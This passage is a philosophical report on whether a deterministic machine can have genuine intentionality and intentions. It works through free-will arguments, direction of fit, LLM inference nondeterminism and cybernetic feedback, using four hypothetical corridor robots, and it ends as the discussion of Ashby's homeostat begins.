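# Can a deterministic artificial agent have genuine intentionality?

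## What is being asked, and about what kind of machine

Intentionality is the property of being about or directed at something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a desire that a mosquito buzz off (an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy) is directed at the mosquito. An iceberg is not about anything. Philosophers have argued since the late nineteenth century over what gives a state this property and whether a purely physical thing can have it. The question here is whether a deterministic machine, one whose present state and input fix exactly one next state, can have states that are really about things and intentions that are really its own.

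Whether a machine can have intentions and whether it can have intentionality are different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing the terms. It traces "intentionality" to the Latin *tendere* and to an image of the mind as a bow whose arrows can point at different targets. An intention is a state of being set on doing something or bringing something about. Every intention has intentionality, since nobody can intend without intending something, but intentionality is much more widespread. Beliefs, hopes, fears and memories all have it, and a person who believes that it rained in Lisbon yesterday need not intend anything. A machine might therefore have states about the world and no intentions. Whether it could act for an end without having any states about the world is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* reports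 the view that some simple organisms are genuine agents and yet represent nothing.

### Aboutness

Franz Brentano, a German philosopher and psychologist, brought the idea of intentionality into modern philosophy in 1874, in *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint*. He wrote that every mental phenomenon has "reference to a content, direction toward an object". A judgment affirms or denies something, for example, and a desire is a desire for something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies three theses in the passage: mental states are directed at things other than themselves, the objects of those states have what Brentano called "intentional inexistence", and all and only mental states have intentionality.

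The last of these bears most directly on machines. Brentano held that no physical phenomenon shows anything like intentionality. If that is right, no arrangement of gears or circuits, deterministic or not, could have a state about anything. But the same reasoning would also rule out intentionality in brains. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) note that philosophers have often cited Brentano's thesis to show that the mind cannot be the brain, a conclusion that is far from generally accepted. Anyone who thinks that brains are physical, and that the thoughts people have with them are about things, must reject the thesis in its full strength. The remaining question is which physical arrangements have intentionality.

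"Intentional inexistence" could mean that the object of thought exists *in* the mind, or that it need not exist at all. Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, argues that analytic philosophers of the later twentieth century misread Brentano on this point. In a remark added in 1911, Brentano says more plainly that the person thinking must exist, but the thing thought of need not.

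Aboutness is an odd relation, as Dennett and Haugeland show by comparing it with sitting next to someone. A person cannot sit next to something that does not exist, but can want a two-ton diamond even if there has never been one. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, anyone who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, but someone who believes that Jones is harmless need not believe that the Mad Strangler is harmless. And a belief about a frog cannot become a belief about a house and remain the same belief, although a chair remains the same chair whoever sits on it. A machine's inner state would have to behave this way too. If a robot's record of a charger really is about a charger, it has to go on being about one after somebody has taken the charger away.

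The *content* of a state is what the state represents, and it is why the state can be true or false, or fulfilled or unfulfilled. *Misrepresentation* occurs when a state's content does not fit the facts, for example when the record puts the charger in an empty room.

*Derived intentionality* is aboutness that something gets from its users, designers or interpreters. Ink marks on a page are about Napoleon because people who have beliefs about Napoleon use them to communicate. On a common view, which Dennett and Haugeland describe in order to reject, the same is true of an encyclopedia, a computer that answers questions from the encyclopedia, and the states of a chess program that stand for board positions. *Original intentionality* is aboutness that does not depend on anyone's interpretation or use. Human thoughts are the usual example.

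The *causal role* of a state is the pattern of causes and effects that links it to inputs, other states and behaviour. Pain, for instance, typically follows injury, makes people want it to stop, and causes them to pull their hands away. Many philosophers hope to explain belief and desire in the same way, by their causes and effects.

### Being set on an end

A belief and an intention can have the same content, as when one person believes that the door is shut and another intends that it be shut. They differ in what has gone wrong when the content doesn't match the world. The usual illustration comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe and is retold by Sobel and Copp (2001) in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the purchases don't match the list, the mistake is in what the man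 did, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Belief is like the detective's record. It has a *mind-to-world* direction of fit because it is supposed to match the facts. Desire and intention are like the shopping list. They have a *world-to-mind* direction of fit because the facts are supposed to come to match them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* likewise groups suspecting and expecting with belief, and hoping and wishing with desire.

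It would be useful if an engineer could tell the direction of fit from the mechanism. *Direction of Fit*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes a hand-shaking robot whose behavior depends on a single parameter. When the parameter is low, the robot keeps its expectation about the handshake and pushes firmly until the handshake matches it, but when the parameter is high, the expectation changes and the grip goes limp. The philosopher Michael Smith drew the distinction more generally, in terms of causal role. Roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person has a perception to the contrary, whereas a desire that it be so tends to persist and move the person to bring it about.

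Sobel and Copp show that this is too simple. A driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot, dry road does not stop believing that the road is dry. A fair-weather fan really wants the team to win, but stops wanting it once the team starts losing. Smith could reply that only a perception the person accepts as evidence should count, but accepting something as evidence is already a kind of belief, which is what he had to explain. So direction of fit seems a poor test, on its own, for which parts of a machine are its beliefs and which are its aims, though it is a good label for where a mistake lies.

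Intention also differs from desire. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) introduced the subject under three headings: the expression of an intention for the future, intentional action, and intention in acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives similar examples: planning to finish an article by the end of the month, typing words intentionally, and typing in order to write an opening sentence. It also describes "pure intending", such as intending to write a book review before opening the book. A person who intends this has in some sense settled the matter, which is more than having a strong wish. Philosophers call this element *commitment*.

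According to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the standard theory of agency, a being can act intentionally if it has the right functional organisation, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way. The theory doesn't specify what the being's parts must be made of, but most of its defenders require the being to actually have inner states with the right contents. Daniel Dennett was more permissive. He used the term *intentional stance* for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. On his approach, it is appropriate to attribute these states to a system when doing so supports successful predictions.

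This report looks for a *spark of intention*, the simplest arrangement of parts that makes "it did this in order to get that" literally true of a machine. It isn't literally true, for example, that water runs downhill in order to reach the sea. A spark of intention requires much less than a human mind, and the definition leaves open whether the machine feels anything.

### Deterministic machines

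A system is deterministic if it obeys the rule

next state = *f*(present state, input)

where *f* is a function, so that each pairing of a state with an input has exactly one result. The rule describes the machine and is silent on whether the universe as a whole is deterministic.

A deterministic machine can appear random if its description omits part of its state. Pressing 7 on a keypad lock opens the bolt only some of the time, because the result also depends on the digits already entered, which are part of the lock's state.

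Most of what programmers call randomness can be handled the same way. Programs usually get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines under *pseudorandom number generator* as a deterministic process that takes a starting value, the seed, and produces numbers that pass statistical tests for randomness. If the generator's current value counts as part of the program's state, the program again has only one next state for each state and input, and it will make the same "random" moves whenever it gets the same seed and inputs. If a program reads a physical noise source and the readings count as input, it still has only one next state given those readings. But if noise inside the machine's working parts altered their steps, the machine would no longer be deterministic in this sense.

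People can easily misjudge from outside whether a large language model is deterministic. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines sent a Qwen3 model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because the server processed requests in batches whose size depended on other users' traffic. Batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds up rounded numbers, which can slightly change the sum. The server was deterministic given the complete set of requests, but it looked random to a single user, who could not see the other requests. When the company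 changed the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. Anyone who claims that a machine is or isn't deterministic therefore has to specify what is part of the machine and what counts as its input.

### Four robots in a corridor

A corridor has eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, with a can of oil in cell 0 and a charger in cell 10. A robot starts in cell 4 and can move one cell per tick of its clock. Ending at the charger is worth 10, ending at the oil is worth 6, and ending anywhere else is worth 0, regardless of the length of the trip. A gate at cell 7 is normally open. When it is closed, a robot coming from the left can get no further than cell 6.

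Four versions of the robot differ only in what fixes their next move.

| Robot | What it reads | What it stores | How it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock robot | Nothing | A count of steps taken | Steps right six times, then stops |
| Feedback robot | The charger's beacon | A target distance of zero | Steps whichever way reduces its distance to the beacon |
| Table robot | Its cell number | A list of 11 moves, one per cell | Makes the move listed for its cell |
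| Chooser robot | Its cell number and the gate | A map of the corridor and the three values | Works out where going left, going right and staying would lead, and takes the best |

The feedback robot uses *feedback* in the engineer's sense (strictly, negative feedback), meaning that the measured difference between its present state and a target state controls what it does. The table robot's list assigns "right" to cells 0 to 9 and "stay" to cell 10. The list contains nothing about chargers, oil, or the purpose of any move.

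The chooser robot works by *ranked choice*. It predicts what each available action would lead to, ranks the results by some property, and takes the action whose result ranks first. In cell 4, it traces each course to its end on its map. Going left leads to the oil, worth 6. Going right leads through the open gate to the charger, worth 10, and staying put leads to nothing. So it steps right to cell 5 and repeats the calculation. In cell 10, "right" and "stay" tie because the wall blocks any move right, so both actions leave the robot at the charger. A fixed rule breaks ties in favour of staying. For now, words like "predicts" and "chooser" refer to computations. Whether they apply to the robot in their full sense is part of the question.

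All four robots are deterministic, and ordinarily each goes from cell 4 to cell 10 in six ticks and stops, so an observer could not tell them apart. If they start in cell 2 instead, the clock robot stops in cell 8, short of the charger, while the other three continue to cell 10. To tell those three apart, an observer has to change the corridor, which is what the gate is for, or look inside the robots.

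### What a judge has to ask

Someone who must decide whether such a machine has a spark of intention, and whether its states are really about anything, needs answers to the following, in this order:

1. Can the machine have alternatives, when its state and input allow only one next state? If it cannot, talk of choice may be empty from the start.
2. Does it correct its errors, so that a gap between where it is and where it is headed changes what it does?
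3. Does it work out where its possible moves would lead, rank the results, and act on the ranking?
4. Does it keep to a choice once it has made one?
5. What evidence would show that it really chooses this way, when a stored list could produce the same moves?
6. Is any state inside it about something, in a way that allows the state to be wrong?
7. Does that meaning belong to the machine, or is it borrowed from the people who built it and wrote in the numbers 10, 6 and 0, as the philosopher John Searle would have said?
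8. Does what the state means make any difference to what happens, or do the voltages and gears do all the work?
9. Which of these features, taken together, would be enough for a first intention, and how much of a mind would still be missing?

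## Can a deterministic machine have alternatives?

In cell 4, the chooser robot works out where going left and going right would lead, and then steps right. Its state and input had already fixed that it would do so. This suggests an objection to calling the step a choice:

1. To choose is to take one of at least two courses of action that are open.
2. In a deterministic system, the present state and input allow exactly one next state.
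3. So only one course of action is ever open to such a system.
4. So it never chooses.

The same argument applies to people if the universe is deterministic. The laws of a deterministic universe permit only one sequence of events from a given initial state, so people in it would never face what the philosopher Christian List calls "forks in the road" (*Agential possibilities*, 2023).

Some writers, such as Rehak (2025) in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, use the argument against AI. Rehak holds that agency requires, among other things, an intention of one's own and "a potentially alternative outcome of action". Rehak argues that current AI systems lack agency because people set their goals and because the systems behave deterministically. Only the objection about determinism matters here. It is separate from the one about goals, since a deterministic machine might have goals of its own.

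Step 3 needs a defence, because "open" could mean several things. The best-known defence is Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument, which Cyr and Gilley (2025) set out in *No Easy Compatibilism*. Let N*p* mean that *p* is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*. Let P describe the whole world at some time before there were people, let L be the laws of nature, and let Q describe something a person does today. The argument uses two rules. Rule Alpha says that nobody has a choice about what is logically necessary. Rule Beta says that if nobody has a choice about *p*, and nobody has a choice about whether *p* implies *q*, then nobody has a choice about *q*.

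1. Necessarily, if P and L, then Q. (This follows from determinism.)
2. Necessarily, if P, then if L then Q. (This restates line 1.)
3. N(if P, then if L then Q), by Alpha.
4. NP, because the past is fixed.
5. N(if L then Q), by Beta from 3 and 4.
6. NL, because the laws are fixed.
7. NQ, by Beta from 5 and 6.

For the robot, P would be its state at switch-on and its inputs since then, L would be the function *f*, and Q would be the step to the right. N would have to mean that the *robot* has no choice, since its designers did have a choice.

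*Compatibilists* hold that free will is compatible with determinism. Those who also think that free will requires alternatives have to reject part of this argument. Some say that a person could have acted otherwise, although the past would then have been different, and others say that the laws would have been different. Neither group claims that anyone can change the past or break a law. Cyr and Gilley count it against both replies that people ordinarily take the past and the laws to limit what they can do. A counterexample to Rule Beta led van Inwagen to revise the argument.

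### Choice as a computation

Gary Drescher, who wrote *Good and Real*, accepts that a deterministic system has only one possible future but denies that this rules out choice. In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009), Drescher imagines a virtual world run by a computer program that specifies how the world begins and how to calculate everything that happens next, so nothing in it could turn out differently. An agent in this world works out that it would get some fruit if it moved right and would fall off a cliff if it moved left. It assigns a positive value to the fruit and a negative value to the fall, so it moves right.

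Drescher thinks that people do more or less the same when they make choices to pursue their goals. On this view, choosing is a computation in which an agent selects an action according to how desirable things would be if it took that action. Someone might object that no choice really occurs, because the program had already determined the result. Drescher replies that, by the same reasoning, nobody ever really adds up a list of numbers, because the numbers had already determined the sum.

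Fatalists conclude that there is no point in doing anything in particular, since nothing can change what will happen. Drescher answers that agents who reason this way do worse. Suppose an engineer gave a copy of the chooser robot an extra rule to stay put whenever the outcome was already determined. The copy would stay in cell 4 and score 0, while the original would reach the charger and score 10. Both are deterministic, and anyone who wanted a robot to reach the charger would build the original. For the same reason, Drescher expects natural selection to favour creatures that choose. The fatalist overlooks *how* the outcome was determined. The robot never steps left, partly because it calculates where a step left would lead.

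Drescher goes further than this argument requires. Suppose a state of the universe has property P if the laws of physics, applied to it, lead to Drescher's right hand being in the air a billion years later. If Drescher raises that hand now, the state of the universe a billion years ago had P. Raising the hand neither changes nor causes the past, yet Drescher claims to have exactly as much choice about whether that past state had P as about whether the hand goes up. This amounts to rejecting line 4 of the Consequence Argument.

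Drescher uses the same idea to recommend taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. A near-perfect predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that the player would leave behind a second box, which holds a thousand dollars. Many people think it is rational to take both, since the contents are already in place. The fruit and cliff examples don't raise this difficulty, because in them each action would cause its result in the ordinary way.

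The comparison with addition shows that a real process takes place in the agent, but it is less clear that this process counts as choice. Many people think that choosing, unlike adding, requires that the agent could have done something else. Drescher also acknowledges having no full theory of what makes it true that the agent *would* fall if it moved left. This is not much of a problem for the corridor robot, since an engineer could send the command "left" to its wheels and watch it reach the oil.

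### One machine, two levels of detail

List agrees with the objector that agents need real alternatives. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) rejects the kind of answer on which the robot could have gone left because it *would* have gone left if left had ranked first. Someone with a deep obsession may be psychologically unable even to try more than one course of action. They might still succeed if they tried something else, but most of us would not say that they could do otherwise.

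List's own argument depends on describing the same system at two levels of detail. For example, a system might have four detailed states, or microstates, where state 1 always leads to state 3 and state 2 always leads to state 4. A coarser description does not distinguish state 1 from state 2.

| Fine description | Coarse description |
|---|---|
| State 1, then state 3 | At the fork, then gone left |
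| State 2, then state 4 | At the fork, then gone right |

In the fine description each starting state has one future. In the coarse description there is a single starting state, and it has two.

List makes this precise with *histories*. A history *h* assigns a state to each moment, and *h*ₜ is the part of it up to time *t*. A system is deterministic if any two possible histories *h* and *h′* that match up to some time *t* are identical, that is, if *h*ₜ = *h′*ₜ implies *h* = *h′*. The two fine histories differ from the first moment, so they meet this condition. The mapping σ from fine states to coarse ones, with σ(1) = σ(2), turns them into coarse histories that match at the first moment and differ at the second, so the coarse system is not deterministic. List defines something as possible at a given time if it happens in at least one history that matches the actual one up to that time. Going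 left and going right are therefore both possible at the fork.

This is possible if the coarse state cannot differ unless the fine state does, and if several fine states can give rise to the same coarse state. List thinks both conditions hold when the fine state is the physical state of a person's brain and surroundings and the coarse state describes that person as an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions. Deterministic physics would then not imply that the agent has only one possible action. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2025) extends the argument to AI systems, which we can describe either as vast numbers of operations in logic gates or as agents pursuing goals.

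A modified corridor robot fits the example exactly. Suppose the oil and the charger are both worth 10, and a pseudorandom generator breaks the tie, sending the robot left if the generator's current number is even and right if it is odd. A description of what the robot "believes" and "wants" would leave out that number. Under that description, the robot in cell 4 could go either way, although its full state determines which way it goes.

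List's argument is harder to apply to the ordinary chooser robot. When the charger is worth 10 and the oil 6, a description of the robot's map, position, reading of the gate and values is enough to determine that it steps right, even if the description leaves out every detail of the circuits. The robot is therefore deterministic at the level of what it "believes" and "wants". List accepts that determinism at this psychological level would rule out the ability to do otherwise, so the argument seems to give this robot alternatives only when its ranking ends in a tie.

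List discusses a related worry about people. If several actions are consistent with an agent's state, the one the agent takes may look like a fluke. List replies that an action can be possible for an agent without being rational. Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "here I stand; I can do no other", could have recanted, but only by betraying his convictions. People sometimes act against their own preferences, so their beliefs and preferences can leave several actions possible while making only one of them rational. This reply doesn't work for the chooser robot, because it never acts against its ranking. List also doesn't claim that machines this simple have free will. A chess computer that picks the highest-scoring move doesn't qualify, because we can explain its moves just as well without mentioning choice.

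### Is the openness only ignorance?

Cyr and Gilley object that List's alternatives are not genuine. A system at the fork is in either state 1 or state 2. If it is in state 1, it will go left, and what would have happened from state 2 is not an alternative for it. They compare this with a video game in which two different strings of code produce the same situation on the screen. The player thinks two outcomes are possible, but each string leads to only one. A player who found out about the code would rightly conclude that there had been no alternative. In their view, the coarse description allows two outcomes only because it leaves out information. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, also argues against List, using a probabilistic model based on List's own assumptions. In this model, determinism at the physical level makes it impossible for the agent to do otherwise.

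In Scientific American's *Free Will Is Real*, List acknowledges that some people would call this sort of openness "merely epistemic", meaning that it reflects only a lack of information, but rejects that interpretation. In the 2012 paper, List argues that our best guide to what exists in any domain is our best theory of that domain. The best theories of human action, such as decision theory, assume that people have several options, and adding or removing an option can change what these theories predict even if nobody takes it. Physics doesn't mention these options, but it doesn't mention beliefs and desires either, and few people conclude that those are unreal. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) adds that a system described at the level of agents may have symmetries that are absent at the physical level, which could help explain why some higher-level regularities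 are real patterns.

Both sides seem partly right about the four states. The coarse pattern doesn't depend on anyone's ignorance. A system at the fork sometimes goes left and sometimes goes right, and this would still be so if everybody could read the microstate. But this is a fact about a kind of state, so it doesn't follow that this particular system could have gone the other way on this occasion with everything about it unchanged, and in fact it could not. Cyr and Gilley also point out that, to get alternatives on a particular occasion, List has to stop holding some of the facts fixed. List would then have to give up the fixity of the past or of the laws, as other compatibilists do. This looks correct, and it shifts the dispute to which facts we should hold fixed when we ask what an agent could have done.

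The linguist Angelika Kratzer, whose work List draws on, holds that "can" always has an implicit "in view of". A traveller can fly from London to Paris in view of the available transport, but perhaps not in view of the fare. In another of Kratzer's examples, a judge wonders whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, and a philosopher, Professor Schielrecht, says the question makes no sense because, given the whole situation, including all the murderer's dispositions, the answer is trivially no. Kratzer thinks the professor has misunderstood the judge, who was asking what the murderer could have done given *certain aspects* of the situation.

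Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett reach a similar position using possible worlds, or complete ways that things might have been. On what they call the narrow method, we decide whether an agent could have done otherwise by looking only at worlds exactly like the actual one up to the moment of action, so in a deterministic world the answer is always no. On their broad method, we allow some "wiggle room" by including worlds that differ slightly from the actual one. List is somewhat sympathetic to the proposal but suggests that it may be ad hoc.

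The corridor example shows the appeal and the weakness of the broad method. With the gate closed, the chooser robot would find that going right leads to nothing and going left leads to oil worth 6, so it would go left. The clock robot would still go right. If the wiggle room includes worlds with a closed gate, then the chooser robot could have gone left and the clock robot could not. But if it also includes worlds in which somebody has rewritten the clock robot's program, then the clock robot could have gone left too. A reasonable limit when judging a machine is to hold its mechanism fixed and vary its inputs.

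A deterministic machine can have alternatives in the sense that it would have acted differently under different conditions, and an engineer can find out which alternatives it has. Even a thermostat has alternatives in this sense, because it would have left the heating off in a warmer room. Having them is at most a precondition for choosing, and the harder question is how the machine settles on one.

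### Agency that needs an open future

The philosopher Helen Steward would not consider such alternatives sufficient. In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Steward defends *agency incompatibilism*, the view that a deterministic world would contain no agents at all, human or animal. Steward holds that to act is to settle a matter that was open until then. In List's example, someone who picks coffee over tea settles that it will be coffee. If the state of the universe long ago had already fixed that choice, the person had nothing left to settle. List finds this conception of agency persuasive and therefore looks for real openness at a higher level.

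In her 1971 lecture *Causality and Determination*, Elizabeth Anscombe held that physical indeterminism was necessary for freedom, though not sufficient. She added that "physical haphazard" might also be the physical counterpart of intentional behaviour in animals that we don't call free. If so, a deterministic machine could have neither free will nor intentions.

Mayr (2022), in *Anscombe and Intentional Agency Incompatibilism (for human and animal agents)*, rejects the arguments for this conclusion. One worry is that if earlier events make a result inevitable, the agent contributes nothing to it. Mayr imagines bank robbers whose threats are so terrible that a clerk cannot help opening the safe. The threats make it inevitable that the safe will open, but only because they make it inevitable that the clerk will open it. The clerk's part would be redundant only if the safe were going to open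 anyway, for instance if the robbers had already entered the code. Similarly, the chooser robot's starting state leads it to make its comparison, and the comparison leads it to step right.

Another worry is that determinism makes agents passive, like someone who catches a virus. Mayr thinks the patient is passive because the decisive factors lie outside the patient's own nature. If Luther's character made it impossible for him to recant, he still acted, and did so because of the kind of person he was. As for settling, Steward herself says that some movements people don't consciously start are still their own, because they could stop or redirect them. Mayr replies that an agent who supervises and intervenes in this way can make a difference to what happens even if earlier causes determined the intervention.

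Mayr also argues that whether behaviour is intentional depends on what the agent would do if circumstances changed. When a cat crouches in order to catch a bird, it must be true that the cat would change course if the bird moved. Such conditionals can be true in a deterministic world. Working out how to reach a given end is also compatible with determinism. A computer programmed to cut energy costs responds to the fact that insulation reduces heating bills, and nobody thinks it has to be indeterministic to do so. Mayr leaves open whether determinism is compatible with the further human capacity to ask whether one's ends are good and adopt new ones as a result.

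These replies are convincing for the modest kind of agency at issue here. The cat seems to be crouching in order to catch the bird, and we can say so without first finding out whether physics is deterministic. But the replies don't show that Steward has misdescribed the ordinary idea of an agent. Someone who is sure that acting means settling something that was open until then can still refuse to call any deterministic thing an agent.

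In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) try to give agents a more independent role without breaking any physical law. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and "agent determinism", in which the agent itself initiates its acts. They think philosophical discussions of free will usually assume agent determinism, and that tracing an act back through causes at a single level never reaches a point where the act begins. In humans, for example, muscle activity leads back to motor neurons, then to the motor cortex, and so on.

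The proposed solution is a system with two sets of laws. The higher level sets a target, and feedback drives the lower level towards it. A sequence at the higher level selects the target and follows its own laws, which the lower level does not fix. Ohmura and colleagues conclude that the lower-level laws alone cannot explain how such a system behaves. The machine can still be deterministic in the sense used here. A computer running the system has to store the sequence, so the sequence is part of the computer's state, and the complete state can still have exactly one successor. The model also sets a higher standard than a spark of intention requires. Pursuing a goal is the first of its four levels, and a robot that heads for the oil when the gate closes arguably reaches the second.

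### Why randomness does not help

Adding chance to a deterministic machine could give it alternatives, but it would also reduce the machine's control over what it does. Philosophers call this the *luck problem*. Suppose that a physical noise source inside the chooser robot reversed its decision one time in twenty. The robot could now go left in the strictest sense, with everything about its past unchanged. But it would have less control over where it ended up, and its occasional trips to the oil would have nothing to do with its ranking. Chance brings no freedom, according to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), because it can only interfere with an agent's ability to determine what it does. The paper traces this point back to Cicero, through Gassendi, Hume and Roderick Chisholm. In List's version, if random events in the brain tipped someone towards coffee, their having coffee would be a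 matter of luck.

Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, argues that modern physics does not support the view that the past predetermines our choices. Potter proposes a model of deliberation in which more than one action is physically open and the agent still controls which one to take, so indeterminism need not make the choice a matter of luck. *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) develops the physical side of this case, arguing that physical states are indefinite throughout the universe, rather than determined with occasional random interruptions. List regards the physics as unsettled because quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations. Engineers design digital hardware so that small physical variations do not change the steps it carries out. A machine can therefore follow a deterministic rule even if Potter is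 right about the universe and about living things.

Language models' answers vary in two ways that people might mistake for alternatives. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how often less likely tokens are picked. At temperature zero, the program takes the most probable token. Rehak attributes the variation in ChatGPT's answers to random parameters that its developers built in deliberately. This explains only part of the variation, since the answers in the Thinking Machines experiment varied with other users' traffic even at temperature zero.

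Someone who uses a shared service at temperature zero therefore cannot count on getting the same answer twice, unless the operator has corrected for this. Neither this variation nor the random sampling at higher temperatures helps the model to choose. A seed usually determines the random draws, and the differences at temperature zero depend on how busy the server was, which has no bearing on which answer is better.

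### What belongs to free will

Much of this dispute concerns free will, on which philosophers and lay people seem to differ. List cites a survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which almost 60% of professional philosophers described themselves as compatibilists. For lay opinion, he cites a 2025 paper by Carstensen and colleagues, "Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism". (Dualists hold that the mind is not physical.) List describes the evidence as not fully conclusive, but says that many lay people see a tension between determinism and agency that involves making choices.

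We can judge whether a machine has intentions without settling much of this. List treats free will as a combination of intentional agency, alternative possibilities, and control over one's actions. Moral responsibility requires a capacity for moral thought as well. A machine could therefore act on intentions while lacking free will and deserving neither praise nor blame. Steward and Anscombe would disagree, because they tie agency or intentional behaviour to an open future. List also connects intention to alternatives, since explaining an action by an intention usually means explaining why the agent did one thing *rather than* another. But the robot's comparison of left and right provides such an explanation whether or not the robot could have gone left from exactly the same state.

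Whether a state is about something has even less to do with whether the machine has alternatives. The chooser robot's map puts the charger in cell 10. If somebody moves the charger, the map no longer fits the corridor, however many next states are possible for the robot. Anscombe had a separate argument from determinism that extends to thoughts and perceptions. She thought that if deterministic laws govern the particles that make up an animal, only the particles cause anything, so the animal's thoughts and perceptions have no effects. Mayr disputes this too, but even if Anscombe were right, thoughts and perceptions could still be about things.

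## Correcting errors by feedback

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that reduces the gap between a present state and an intended one. Wiener and Bigelow worked with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth to extend the idea to machines, animals and people. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) argued that some machines have purposes in their own right. (*Teleology* is explanation by ends or purposes.) The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

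### Why a torpedo has a purpose and a clock does not

Rosenblueth and colleagues classify behaviour by how an object and its surroundings affect each other, ignoring how the object works inside. Behaviour is *active* if the object itself supplies the energy, which a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is *purposeful* if we may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. Purposeful behaviour may involve feedback. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism receives signals from its target all the way, whereas a snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the movement. Feedback may in turn involve prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba simply follows the source it reacts to.

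Somebody designed the clock for a purpose, and it moves in an orderly way, but it does not move towards a final condition. People can use a gun for a purpose, but they can also fire it at random. The torpedo differs from both because reaching a target is part of how it works. Rosenblueth and colleagues concede that the phrase "may be interpreted" is vague. They defend the idea of purpose by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass selects an end, the glass at the mouth, and does not command particular muscles to contract by particular amounts.

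Rosenblueth and colleagues are inconsistent about whether machines like the clock robot behave purposefully. They count some behaviour without feedback as purposeful, such as that of a machine set to hit a lamp although it cannot detect light. But they also suggest that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback, because some signal from the goal has to direct it. They reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by how far the agent still is from its goal.

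In this sense, they write, teleology "is not opposed to determinism, but to non-teleology". They thought teleology had been discredited chiefly because people took it to require a cause that comes later than its effect. Feedback requires no such cause. In a toilet tank, an example from *The Engineering of Purpose*, a falling water level lowers a float, the float opens a valve, water flows in, and the rising float shuts the valve. These causes form a loop, but each comes before its effect. Likewise, the feedback robot moves its wheels in response to its present distance from the beacon, so its later arrival at the charger does not have to cause the movement.

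### Gain

Suppose that a robot on an open track can move any distance in one tick, and let *e* be its error, the distance it still has to go to reach a beacon. On each tick it moves by *g* × *e*, where *g* is a fixed number called the *gain*. The error on the next tick is then

new error = *e* − *g* × *e* = (1 − *g*) × *e*

If the robot starts 6 metres short and the gain is 0.5, the error halves each time: 6, 3, 1.5, 0.75. If the gain is 2.2, each error is −1.2 times the one before: 6, −7.2, 8.64, −10.37. A negative error means the robot has gone past the beacon. Each time, it turns back in the correct direction but ends up further away than before.

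The error shrinks only if the gain is between 0 and 2. A gain of 1 takes the robot to the beacon in one move, and a gain of 1.5 makes it overshoot by less each time. At exactly 2, it swings forever between 6 metres short of the beacon and 6 metres past it. If the gain is negative, the robot moves away from the beacon, which engineers call positive feedback.

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same failure in a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots by more each time. They compare it with patients who have a disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely as it approaches, and the water spills. The patient obviously still means to drink, so failing to reach a target is poor evidence that there was no target.

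The feedback robot in the corridor avoids the problem because it uses only the direction of the error and moves one cell at a time, whatever the distance.

### Pushing the robots

One can test whether a machine corrects its errors by introducing one. Suppose the clock robot and the feedback robot both start in cell 4. After two ticks both are in cell 6, and somebody pushes each of them back two cells. The clock robot has counted two steps, so it takes its remaining four and stops in cell 8. The feedback robot now reads a distance of 6 instead of 4, so it keeps stepping right until the distance is zero and reaches the charger two ticks late.

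The table robot also passes this test, because its list contains "right" for every cell from 0 to 9. But if somebody moves the charger and its beacon to cell 8, the feedback robot stops there, while the table robot carries on to cell 10. Whether the table robot has feedback depends on how strictly one uses the word. Each of its moves changes the cell number it reads next, so there is a loop, and from outside it looks as if it is correcting its distance from cell 10. But it never measures the gap between its position and its destination. Classifying machines by behaviour alone can miss this, so a judge who can open the machine should do so.

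### Feedback that changes the mechanism

An ordinary feedback loop cannot repair itself, so a robot with a gain of 2.2 will swing more and more widely until something breaks. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could recover from such instability. Ashby (1952) wanted to show in *Design for a Brain* that a system can be entirely mechanical and still adapt to its circumstances as animals do.

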